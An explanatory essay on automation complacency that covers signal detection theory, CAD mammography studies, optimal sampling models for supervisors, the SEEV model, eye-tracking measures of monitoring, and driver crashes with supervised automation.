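Someone who looks every 30 seconds catches a third of the faults, and someone who looks every 12 seconds catches 83%. These figures are close to the two groups' results, but detection scores alone don't show how often people looked. A person who looks every 12 seconds but recognises only 40% of the faults they look at would also catch a third. That person needs a clearer display or better training, whereas the person who looks every 30 seconds needs to look more often. Even an ideal supervisor would miss some failures. A diligent observer who looks every 12 seconds and recognises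 every fault they see will still miss one in six, because those faults come and go between looks.

Then there is the threshold for responding. A wavering pointer is ambiguous, and the supervisor has to decide how far it must move before it counts as a fault. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates this threshold from the ability to tell faults from normal wavering. It treats each look as giving the supervisor a certain amount of evidence that something is wrong. The evidence varies from look to look, following one bell curve when all is well and another, further to the right, when there is a fault. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, $d'$. The threshold, $c$, is the amount of evidence at which the supervisor responds, measured here from the centre of the "all is well" curve. If $\Phi$ is the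 cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-c).$$

Take a supervisor with $d' = 2$ who responds at $c = 1$. They catch $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, of faults. If they become more cautious about responding and move the threshold to $c = 2$, they catch $\Phi(0)$, or 50%. They are looking just as often, and seeing just as well, as before. Now compare a supervisor who keeps the original threshold but pays attention to the gauges only 60% of the time:

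| Supervisor | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Always looks, threshold at 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Always looks, threshold at 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Looks 60% of the time, threshold at 1 | 50% | 10% |

An experimenter cannot tell the last two apart by counting only missed faults. Counting false alarms as well might distinguish them, although real data are rarely this neat.

The higher threshold isn't necessarily a fault, either. For someone who wants to minimise the total cost of their errors, the best threshold is

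$$c^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a fault is present at any given look. If the two errors cost the same and a fault is present at 12% of looks, the best threshold is almost exactly 2, so this supervisor ought to miss half of the faults. If a miss costs seven times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold drops back to about 1. An experimenter who wants to call the missed faults a failing has to say what the errors cost, and participants in a laboratory may have no idea.

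### Cancers without prompts

These distinctions are very important in breast screening, where specialists called readers examine X-ray images of the breast (mammograms) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) places marks called prompts on areas that might show cancer. Readers are meant to study the mammograms as usual and use the prompts only to check that they haven't overlooked anything.

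In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how readers respond when the computer is wrong. They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and deliberately selected 20 cancers that CAD had missed, either by placing no prompt or by prompting the wrong place. Twenty readers who had already used the tool in a large trial examined these cases with its prompts. The readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial.

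The cases might just have been hard, so 19 other readers examined the same films without CAD. They recalled 68% of the cancers. The gap between the two groups was widest for cancers on which CAD had placed no prompts. Readers without CAD recalled 46% of these, and readers with it recalled 21%.

Several things complicate what looks like a clear case of complacency. The researchers could not assign readers to CAD at random, because they thought of the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Skill also varied widely within each group. Among readers without CAD, the best recalled 87% of the cancers and the worst 50%. Six senior readers later reviewed the films, and from their comments Alberdi and colleagues judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding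 these raised the figures for unprompted cancers to 54% without CAD and 33% with it, which is still a large difference.

The results for healthy women suggest that readers may have missed more cancers with CAD because they raised their threshold for recall. Among healthy women whose films had no prompts, readers wrongly recalled 12% without CAD and 6% with it, a statistically significant drop. A higher threshold alone would reduce both false recalls and cancers found. Without CAD, the 54% hit rate and 12% false-recall rate imply a $d'$ of about 1.3. If $d'$ stayed the same, raising the threshold enough to halve the false recalls would lower the hit rate to about 39%. The actual hit rate with CAD was 33%, so the higher threshold would account for roughly 15 of the 21 percentage points lost. This estimate is only a rough guide because it pools different readers and films, and the comparison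 was not randomised. Still, it suggests that much of the drop in hit rate could have occurred without readers examining the films any less.

Any assumption these readers made about films without prompts was also probably reasonable, because they had learned from experience what such films usually meant. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had included only one or two cancers without prompts, alongside between six and eleven healthy cases without prompts. A film without prompts therefore had between an 8% and a 25% chance of showing cancer, well below the chance for the set as a whole. Alberdi and colleagues raised this to 9 in 27, or 33%, in the new set and deliberately made the change hard to notice. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

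In 2004 the researchers thought it likely that at least some readers had become complacent and cut their search short. They also suggested that readers might have seen the abnormality and taken the missing prompt as reassurance that it was harmless. Five years later, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argued that their findings could not be put down to complacency and could coexist with readers' open mistrust of the tool. They drew a diagram of the ways in which an alerting tool can cause people to miss things. It still has a place for readers handing over responsibility to the computer, but it includes several other routes:

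- Readers learn that films without prompts are usually clear, and sensibly spend less time on them. Now and then this costs them a cancer.
- False prompts take time and effort to dismiss, which leaves less of both for the rest of the film. A reader can miss a cancer in this way without relying on the computer at all.
- A correct prompt surrounded by obviously false ones loses its force, so the reader dismisses it with the others.
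- Readers treat the prompts as a diagnosis, and let a suspicious feature pass because the computer did not mark it. The tool's instructions forbid this.
- Readers demand stronger evidence before recalling anyone. The tool leads them to recall more women, and a screening programme can only cope with so many recalls, so they become stricter about everything else.

In a handbook chapter in *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues give a different account of the threshold. A reader who is unsure about a feature and knows that prompts are coming may provisionally decide against recall and wait to see what the computer marks. If it marks nothing, the decision stands. This reader never reverses a decision because of a missing prompt and never breaks a rule, yet would have recalled the same woman without the computer. This would be hard to prevent with rules and training. There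 is also direct evidence that readers use prompts to settle doubts. One told observers that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that they would probably recall after seeing it.

The first alternative on the list is hard to separate from complacency because the behaviour is the same. In both cases, the reader searches less because they expect the film to be clear. This is complacent only if the expectation was unjustified or the time saved was not worth the risk, and a missed cancer doesn't show whether either was true.

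In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) analysed the paper forms on which the original trial's 50 readers had marked each suspicious feature. Every reader had examined every case both with and without CAD, so the analysis did not depend on comparing different readers. When a cancerous feature had no correct prompt, using CAD lowered the chance that a reader would mark it by 4.7 percentage points, and the chance that they would judge it suspicious by 3.7 points. When the feature had a correct prompt, CAD raised both chances by about 2 points. These opposite effects cancelled out, which helps to explain why the original trial found no overall effect of the tool. Missing prompts did harm readers' decisions, but by far less than the 2004 comparison suggests, at least with the trial's more typical mix of cases.

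The forms also showed that in about 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with cancer, the reader had picked out something other than the cancer. The trial had counted all of these as hits. Neither a hit nor a miss, then, proves whether the reader looked properly.

The problem persists with newer tools. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's screening programme examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On these cases, eye tracking showed that their rate of fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. This 6% drop seems too small to explain sensitivity falling by nearly half, though the fixation rate doesn't show whether the readers looked in the right places.

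The readers also did better on healthy women whose films the AI had wrongly marked, correctly clearing a median of 39% of these cases with the AI and 21% without it. People who simply followed the AI would have done worse. Fewer recalls of both kinds again suggest a higher threshold, although every reader saw the cases without AI first, so some of the change may come from seeing them a second time. Reading times support another of Alberdi's alternatives. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median of 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, so prompts seem to take up time that a busy reader might have spent on the rest of the film.

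## How often a supervisor ought to look

A supervisor can miss a failure while looking exactly as often as they should. The psychologist Neville Moray based his criticism of complacency research on this point. In 2000, he and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying the best possible behaviour as a benchmark. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) summarises the argument as saying that complacency implies under-sampling (checking a source of information less often than one should), not missed signals.

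In a 2003 paper, Moray classified supervisors by how often they sample compared with an optimal observer. Those who sample less often are complacent, those who sample more often are sceptical, and those who sample at the optimal rate are "eutactic".

A eutactic supervisor, one who checks the automation at the best interval, will still miss some faults if there is other work to do. The diligent observer who looked every 12 seconds missed one in six. Catching those faults would mean looking away from the other work more often, and if 12 seconds is the best interval, the loss would outweigh the gain. A supervisor who never misses a fault may therefore be neglecting other work.

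Merritt and colleagues note that definitions of complacency generally require monitoring below an optimal or normative rate, yet researchers have often scored only missed or late detections. Under-sampling is necessary for complacency but does not establish it, because Moray's test measures how often a supervisor looks but not why.

### Looking often enough to follow a pointer

The oldest answer to "how often?" comes from communications engineering. Suppose a signal contains no frequency higher than $W$ cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). According to the sampling theorem, associated with Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, someone who reads the signal at a steady rate of at least $2W$ times a second can reconstruct all of it. The longest permissible interval between looks is therefore

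$$T = \frac{1}{2W}.$$

A supervisor ought to look at least once every 5 seconds at a gauge whose fastest movement has a frequency of 0.1 Hz. A pointer moving at that frequency swings up and back every 10 seconds, so someone who looked only that often would find it in the same place each time and might conclude that it never moved.

John Senders, an American engineering psychologist, proposed that people watching instruments behave roughly as the theorem requires. In an experiment published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The pointers moved randomly, with top frequencies from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz, and a film camera recorded the students' eyes. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, report the line that fitted the results:

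$$\text{looks per second} = 0.05 + 2.44W.$$

The slope is fairly close to the 2 that the theorem requires. But when Senders gave six dials to five high-school students, each with at least ten hours of training, the line became $0.18 + 0.61W$. The students looked at the slowest dial (0.03 Hz) about every 5 seconds, when every 17 would have been enough, and at the fastest (0.48 Hz) about every 2 seconds, when the theorem required a look every second.

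By Moray's test, the students were sceptical about the slow dial and complacent about the fast one. No automation was involved, and nobody had told them that the fast dial was safe. Senders suggested more ordinary explanations, such as overload and forgetting where a pointer had been. He also suggested that people might read a pointer's speed as well as its position. An extended version of the theorem shows that someone who can do both needs only $W$ looks per second. This lowers the requirement for the fastest dial to 0.48 looks per second, and the students managed about 0.47. If the researcher assumes that people can read speed at a glance, the students therefore count as eutactic on that dial rather than complacent.

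Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold. The overall relationship between frequency and looking was almost the same as in Senders's experiment, even though the students had practised for only 20 seconds on a single dial. They pressed the key within half a second of about half the crossings. The students had no other task and no automation to rely on, so a low detection rate can mean just that a task is hard.

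The replication also recorded where the pointers were at each moment, which Senders's equipment could not do. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast-moving pointers also attracted looks because they were more salient, meaning they stood out more. The slope was 1.00 with the busiest dials in the middle of the screen but fell to 0.44 with them at the edges, where looking at them took longer eye movements and so more effort.

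Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, had already suggested that the time until the next look depends on what the observer read at the last one. This is sensible, since a pointer near its limit needs another look sooner than one far from it. But it makes complacency harder to identify from an average, because two supervisors can make the same number of looks per hour and time them very differently.

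The theorem is also limited as a standard for supervising automation because it gives the sampling rate needed to reconstruct a continuous signal, whereas a supervisor usually wants to know only whether something has gone wrong. A sudden failure, such as a GPS receiver losing its antenna, has no highest frequency to put into the formula. The formula also leaves out the time and attention each look takes and the consequences of a failure.

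### Putting a price on a look

Researchers began accounting for consequences in the 1960s. In a model by Jaime Carbonell, which Eisma and colleagues describe, an observer divides attention among several instruments. Each instrument's risk depends on how likely it is to have exceeded its limit and how serious that would be, and the risk grows until the observer looks again. The best strategy is to look at the instrument with the highest risk. Sheridan (1970), in *On how often the supervisor should sample*, worked out how long someone controlling a process should wait between samples to get the most benefit.

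A much simpler model, made up here for illustration, shows what the optimal rate depends on. A supervisor looks at a machine every $T$ seconds, and each look takes time from other work, a loss of $k$. Failures arrive at random at a rate of $f$ per second, and each causes a loss of $c$ per second until the supervisor notices it. Every look reveals any failure that is present.

Looking costs $k/T$ per second. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two looks, so it lasts $T/2$ seconds on average before the supervisor sees it. The total cost per second is

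$$C(T) = \frac{k}{T} + \frac{fcT}{2}.$$

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

$$-\frac{k}{T^2} + \frac{fc}{2} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{fc}}.$$

With $k = 1$, $c = 10$ and one failure per 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours), the best interval between looks is about 45 seconds. If failures are 100 times rarer, it is about 447 seconds, or seven and a half minutes. A supervisor should therefore look less often when automation is more reliable, but the interval grows only tenfold when the failure rate falls a hundredfold.

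Small departures from the optimum add little to the total cost. Waiting twice as long as the optimum between looks raises the total cost by only 25%, and so does looking twice as often. Waiting ten times as long multiplies it by about five. If an experiment finds that someone looks slightly less often than the optimum, the difference therefore matters little, even if it is statistically significant.

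People sometimes look more often than they should. *Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment in which participants decided when to sample a fluctuating process and predicted its value between samples. Each sample and each prediction error carried a penalty. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when these were the best choice, which made them sceptical in Moray's terms.

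### Failures with a deadline

Many failures do their harm all at once instead of adding a little each second. A car drifting towards a barrier does no damage until it hits. Suppose the supervisor has $D$ seconds to catch a failure, after which a loss of $L$ is certain.

Anyone who looks at least every $D$ seconds catches every failure in time. There is no point in looking more often than that, so the cheapest way to be completely safe is to look every $D$ seconds, at a cost of $k/D$ per second. With a longer interval, the supervisor catches a fraction $D/T$ of the failures and the cost per second is

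$$C(T) = \frac{k}{T} + fL\left(1 - \frac{D}{T}\right) = fL + \frac{k - fLD}{T}.$$

The best policy depends on the sign of $k - fLD$, and looking occasionally is never the single best policy in this model. If $k$ is less than $fLD$, the second term is negative, and shortening the interval lowers the cost until $T = D$. If $k$ is greater than $fLD$, any looking raises the cost, so the best policy is never to look.

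A supervisor who never checks can therefore be eutactic rather than negligent. Most people, for example, never check the temperature of their refrigerators. Checking every hour would occasionally save some food, but it isn't worth the trouble.

### Whose costs?

Both formulas need a value for the harm a failure causes, but the supervisor may suffer only a small part of that harm. Suppose an operator suffers a hundredth of it and the public suffers the rest. The table still uses a cost of 1 per look and a failure rate of one per 10,000 seconds, and the last two columns use a ten-second deadline.

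| Costs counted | Cost per second of a failure | Best interval | Loss after the deadline | Best policy with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own | 0.1 | 447 seconds | 100 | Never look |
| Everyone's | 10 | 45 seconds | 10,000 | Look every 10 seconds |

An operator who looks every 447 seconds is eutactic if only their own costs count, but looks far too rarely if everyone's costs are included. With the deadline, the choice of whose costs to count determines whether the operator should look at all. That choice can't be settled mathematically. For a driver on a public road or a pilot with passengers, there is a strong case for counting everyone's costs, since the law and professional rules exist partly to make people take account of harm to others.

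An employer can also affect how often operators ought to look. Penalising them for falling behind with their other work raises $k$, which lengthens the interval that is best for the operators themselves. Moray and Inagaki worried about blame in cases like this, warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance).

So far, the operator has checked every 447 seconds either because failures really were 100 times rarer or because the operator bore only a hundredth of the harm. An operator who cares about the harm to everyone would also check this often if they wrongly believed that failures were 100 times rarer than they are. Only this last operator is complacent in the full sense, since they check too little because of an unjustified assumption, whereas the operator with little to lose knows exactly how often the machine fails.

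### An optimum for the gauge experiment

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson made the most direct attempt to apply Moray's test by repeating the 1993 gauge experiment with an eye tracker. Twenty-four people each completed 12 ten-minute blocks, with the automated routine's reliability constantly high, constantly low or alternating between the two.

The group with constantly high reliability caught the fewest failures and looked at the gauges significantly less than the other groups. To find out whether they looked too little, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated how an ideal participant would divide their looks. They assumed that people can look at only one task at a time. Earlier work by Moray had put the shortest look in real tasks at half a second for experienced operators, so they allowed a full second for beginners. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the looks per second at the gauges, the tracking task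 and the fuel display, then

$$x + y + z \leq 1.$$

Each task had a penalty, from 1 for someone who never looked at it to 0 for someone who looked every second. For the gauges, the penalty was the share of the routine's failures that the person missed. For the other two tasks, it was the share of time that the target or the fuel level spent outside its limits. To estimate how quickly each penalty fell as people looked more often, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at one task at a time to the beat of a metronome. They then found the looking rates that gave the lowest total penalty.

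The ideal participant looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These intervals are almost the same for both levels of reliability. Since a fault stayed visible for ten seconds, someone following this pattern would catch almost every one and still do well at the other tasks. If the model is right, Moray's argument that even an optimal observer misses signals does little to excuse these participants.

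The identical optimum, which seems to contradict the idea that reliable automation deserves less attention, follows largely from how Bagheri and Jamieson defined the cost. A ten-minute block contained two failures for the reliable routine and seven for the unreliable one. Missing every failure in a block had a cost of 1 for either routine, so a single miss counted three and a half times as heavily with the reliable one. If each miss does the same harm, as in Moray's reasoning, an observer has less reason to look at a source that seldom fails.

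The faults cleared after ten seconds, so the deadline model applies, and it shows how much this choice matters. If each miss causes a loss $L$, looking every ten seconds is worthwhile with the reliable routine only if the loss from each look is less than $L/30$, whereas with the unreliable routine it can be up to about $L/9$. If each look causes a loss of $L/20$, the best policy is to check the unreliable routine every ten seconds and ignore the reliable one.

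In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, a look that reveals nothing has no direct penalty, and the participant loses only the chance to look at something else. They recognised that this leaves something out. A participant who looks once every 4.3 seconds makes about 140 looks in a block, which reveal seven failures with the unreliable routine and only two with the reliable one. Bagheri and Jamieson cite a 1963 argument by Jerison and Wing that detecting something reinforces the habit of looking, so people with reliable automation may look less because their looks so rarely reveal a failure. On this account, they are responding to the task and need not hold a mistaken belief.

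How often a supervisor ought to look also depends on how important each task is. Bagheri and Jamieson treated all three tasks as equally important, and told participants so. Parasuraman and colleagues had told their participants to focus on tracking and fuel, so the optimal rate of checking the gauges was probably lower for them.

The reliable-routine group watched the gauges significantly less efficiently than the optimum, while the groups with varying reliability did not differ significantly from it. The reliable-routine group's monitoring became less efficient over the first three blocks but then began to improve, and by the eighth block it was about as efficient as the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance, because complacency should grow as people spend longer with reliable automation.

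That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The improvement is evidence against complacency that steadily deepens, but complacency could also begin as an unjustified assumption that people gradually lose. There were only about six people in each group, and the change in overall cost across blocks fell just short of statistical significance. Oddly, the group still detected significantly fewer failures after its looking had caught up. Detection was a crude measure, though, because each block had only two failures and each person could score only 0, 50 or 100%. Some people may also have looked at a faulty gauge without recognising the fault.

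Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that their model has limits. It assumes that people look at regular intervals, although they probably check the fuel more often as it nears a limit. It also assumes that they never look away from the screen, but they had to look at the keyboard to operate the pumps. Nobody could quite achieve the optimum, so a participant can fall short of it without being at fault, and Bagheri and Jamieson advised using it as a reference for comparing strategies, not as a target.

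Their calculation also casts doubt on the task itself. Someone who looked at the gauges every 4.3 seconds would catch almost all the faults even without automation. Automating the gauges therefore saves a conscientious supervisor almost no looking, and frees much time only for people who don't check the automation properly.

### Four influences on where people look

Optimal models say where people should look. The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced in 2003, predicts where they will. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and it is usually written as

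$$P(\text{look}) = sS - eE + xX + vV,$$

where the small letters are weights. Salience ($S$) is how much a source stands out, and effort ($E$) is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Expectancy ($X$) is how often the person thinks something will happen there, which for a dial corresponds to its frequency. Value ($V$) is the importance of noticing what happens, or the cost of missing it. The result is best read as a relative score for each source, since a weighted sum need not lie between 0 and 1.

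A well-informed supervisor would be guided mainly by expectancy and value, which are close to the failure rate and the seriousness of failure in the models above. Salience and effort largely depend on the design of the workplace. On the Royal Majesty, salience, effort and expectancy all made the officers less likely to look at the GPS receiver, and only its value made them more likely to. Calling the result complacency accounts for expectancy but not for the position of the receiver or the size of the letters.

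The four influences are difficult to separate in practice. In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues reported on where 40 pilots looked while landing, and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest. Fitts's team hadn't recorded the instruments' readings, so nobody could check. Eisma and colleagues point out a similar overlap within SEEV. A high-frequency dial moves faster and so is more salient, and people may also assume it is important.

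### When nobody can calculate the optimum

The obvious objection to Moray's test is that outside a laboratory nobody can calculate how often a supervisor should look. To do so, Bagheri and Jamieson needed a fixed simulation, three tasks of equal importance and a pilot study with a metronome. A driver on a motorway has mirrors, signs, passengers and weather to deal with, and the carmaker may not know how often its system fails on that road. If complacency requires looking less often than the right rate, nobody can show that a particular driver is complacent.

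Observing what competent people do provides a rough substitute. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (Jokinen et al., 2021) describes drivers as weighing the probable consequences of switching between the road and other tasks, rather than following fixed rules. It cites a 1993 model by Walter Wierwille in which glances away from the road average between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, depending on the traffic. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 46 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 306 metres in ten. But common practice is not necessarily optimal, and someone supervising a machine may need to look more or less often than someone steering by hand.

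Parasuraman and Manzey relax the requirement. Their definition of complacency requires monitoring below "some standard or optimum", so a researcher who cannot calculate an optimum can still state a defensible standard and measure against it. Setting a standard is easy in some tasks, for example where an experimenter can list every piece of information a person needs to verify a machine's advice. But the verdict is only as good as the standard. A full check of every item may be more than an optimal supervisor would do, in which case the researcher will count some eutactic people as complacent.

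Rough figures can sometimes settle the matter anyway. Suppose a Level 2 car meets a hazard it can't handle once in every 100 hours of driving, the driver has three seconds to react, and a glance at the road costs the driver one cent's worth of whatever else they were doing. The deadline model says that looking every three seconds pays if

$$L > \frac{k}{fD} = \frac{\$0.01 \times 360{,}000}{3} = \$1{,}200.$$

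Most motorway crashes cost more than that. If the car fails only once in 10,000 hours, the figure rises to $120,000, which is more than the cost of a dented car but far less than most governments' estimates of the value of a life. We can conclude that a driver who reads for a minute at a time is looking too rarely without knowing the exact failure rate. For a driver who glances away for four seconds on an empty road, the same calculation depends on guesses about the deadline, so we may not know whether that driver is looking often enough.

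## What eye movements show and do not show

Knowing how often a supervisor should look is useful only if someone can also find out how often they do. An eye tracker is the best tool for this, and the most direct way to detect what Moray called under-sampling, because it lets researchers study checking itself instead of inferring it from missed failures. But people can look at something without taking it in, and they look away for many reasons besides trust.

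### From gaze to numbers

An eye tracker is a camera with software that estimates where a person is looking. Most shine infrared light at the eyes and work out the direction of gaze from the positions of the pupil and the reflection. The trackers in the driving simulators described below took 60 readings a second.

When analyzing eye movements, researchers usually separate fixations from saccades, the quick jumps between them. They also mark out areas of interest, such as the road ahead or a gauge. A glance begins when the eyes move to one of these areas and ends when they leave it, so it can contain several fixations. Researchers also have to decide how to classify ambiguous cases. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, counted any eye closure longer than 150 milliseconds, including a long blink, as a glance off the road.

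The simplest measures are the number of glances at an area, their length and the share of time they take up. Research on driving often uses "percent road centre", the percentage of gaze readings that fall inside a box around the middle of the road. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025) used a box 20 degrees wide and 15 high, centred on the direction in which each driver looked most often. Other researchers have used circles, or boxes as narrow as 8 degrees, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable. Centring the box on each driver's most frequent gaze direction could also mislead, because if a driver spent most of a journey watching a phone, the box would be centred on the phone instead of the road.

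Dispersion measures how widely the eyes roam, using the standard deviation of the gaze angles. Researchers usually calculate it separately for horizontal and vertical movement. A driver who stares at the car in front has low dispersion, while one who keeps checking both mirrors has high horizontal dispersion.

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how unpredictable gaze is. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Entropy Metrics for Mental Workload Estimation are Heterogenous*, used two versions. To calculate either, a researcher divides the view into areas and finds the proportion of fixations, $p_i$, that land in each area $i$. Stationary gaze entropy is then

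$$H_s = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose there are four areas: the road, the mirrors, the dashboard and a phone. A driver who looks at all four equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum. A driver who makes 85% of their fixations on the road and 5% on each of the others has an entropy of about 0.85 bits. A driver who makes 85% of their fixations on the phone and 5% on each of the others has the same entropy, because the formula uses only the proportions, not which area each one belongs to.

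Gaze transition entropy takes account of order. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that a fixation in area $i$ leads to one in area $j$, then

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij}.$$

A driver who strictly alternates between the road and the dashboard has a stationary entropy of 1 bit but a transition entropy of 0, because each fixation predicts the next. If the driver chose between the two at random with equal probability, both entropies would be 1 bit. High transition entropy indicates erratic scanning, and low transition entropy indicates a fixed routine. Goodridge and colleagues cite a proposal that the best level for monitoring a scene lies between these extremes.

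### Do fewer looks mean more trust?

Many researchers use gaze to measure trust, reasoning that people who trust a machine feel less need to check it. Much of the support for this in driving comes from a 2016 experiment by Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues, in which 35 people worked on a visually demanding task in a simulated self-driving car. Those who reported more trust tended to check the automation less often, and increases in trust over the session went with decreases in checking. Hergeth and colleagues concluded that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour, and that with further refinement researchers might infer trust from it. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a later paper that Hergeth co-wrote, describes the relationship as strong.

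Even if trust and checking are strongly related across a group, judging one person's trust from their checking can easily be wrong. If the correlation were −0.7, for example, trust would account for only about half of the variation in checking. Someone who rarely checked might be unusually trusting, or unusually absorbed in the other task.

The experiment also provides little evidence about complacency. It concerned highly automated driving, which doesn't require the driver to watch the road all the time, and the researchers had given participants something else to look at.

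Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed 30 measures of trust and found that eye tracking was the most common physiological measure. They recommend counting glances at the automation only when trust is relevant, meaning that the person is uncertain how the machine will perform and has something to lose if it performs badly. A glance at the dashboard while the car waits at a red light is probably not evidence about trust. Researchers also need to predict beforehand how gaze should change with trust, or they may mistake the effect of something else for an effect of trust. Measures based on the pattern of eye movements, rather than the number and length of looks, have given inconsistent results.

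Drnec and colleagues noted that people sometimes keep using a system they distrust. Kohn and colleagues call working back from behaviour to its cause an "inverse problem", and advise researchers to use questionnaires alongside behavioural measures.

Adding a questionnaire helps only if it measures trust well. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes methods of measuring trust as often lacking objectivity, reliability and validity. When a weak questionnaire disagrees with gaze data, it is hard to know which to believe. Even if they agree, both may reflect something other than trust, such as how interesting the participant found the other task.

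Researchers studying complacency may do better to set trust aside and use gaze as evidence of how often people check the automation.

### Controllers who missed a conflict

The best evidence that reduced looking leads to missed failures comes from air traffic control. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published experiments in which controllers worked with and without an automated aid for detecting conflicts (aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had failed to point out had looked at the radar display less with the aid than without it, while those who detected the conflict had not looked less.

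This result fills a gap left by the 1993 gauge experiment, which did not record gaze. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers also worked without the aid, which gave a benchmark for how much they looked at the radar when they had to find conflicts themselves. The controllers who caught the conflict kept looking at the radar as before, so it was possible to keep watching it with the aid available.

The researchers could assign the aid but could not assign people to miss the conflict, so those who missed it and those who caught it may have differed in skill or alertness as well as in how they used the aid. Controllers can also look less than before without looking too little, and their eye movements don't show whether they thought the aid would catch everything. The study does establish a link between less looking and a missed failure in the same people, which most research on complacency does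 not.

### Looking at the problem and missing it

A supervisor who deals with a failure has to do several things in a row. Leaving out lucky guesses, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{respond}) = P(\text{look}) \times P(\text{notice} \mid \text{look}) \times P(\text{act in time} \mid \text{notice}).$$

An eye tracker measures only the first term. Several experiments suggest that the other two are not always close to 1, so gaze data may leave out much of what a researcher needs.

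In 1997, Duley and colleagues used the tracking and gauge-monitoring tasks from the flight simulation, but superimposed the gauges on the tracking display to keep them in view. Participants had to watch the target to keep it in place, so they could hardly avoid having the gauges in view. They would have scored very well on an eye-tracking measure of looking at the gauges, yet they still missed failures of the automated monitoring. People can evidently stop attending to a display without moving their eyes from it, so moving a display to where they are already looking won't necessarily prevent them from missing failures.

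*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on a test track in Sweden with 106 drivers, all employees of Volvo Cars. The crash results come from the last two experiments, which had 76 drivers. For 30 minutes, each participant supervised a Volvo with special software as it drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. Then the vehicle in front swerved to reveal either a stationary inflatable car or a bag of rubbish. The participant's car did not brake or give a warning.

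Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. This is probably the test the Irish Times described. With so few drivers, the true rate among similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%, but even 19% is high for an obstacle in plain sight.

The drivers had some warning. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, who analysed the same 76 drives, the object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, as the road passed over a crest. The vehicle in front then hid it until about three seconds before impact. The drivers had also been told about the system's limits. Sixteen had received written instructions and the other 60 classroom training, with examples of situations in which they would have to step in, including objects in the lane.

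The 28% figure reflects only where drivers were looking, not whether their hands were on the wheel. The researchers required 30 of the 76 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and let the other 46 put them where they liked. The two groups crashed at similar rates. This is good evidence that holding the wheel doesn't prevent such crashes, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference, because with groups of this size the rates would have had to differ by roughly 20 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

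The drivers who crashed seem to have wrongly predicted what the car would do. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of them said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and 77% said they had not realised that they needed to act or had realised too late. They were slower than the other drivers at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the object crashed, though they gave that rating after the event. The researchers had also told participants that the study was about their experience of "autonomous driving", which could have encouraged some to expect more from the car than their training justified.

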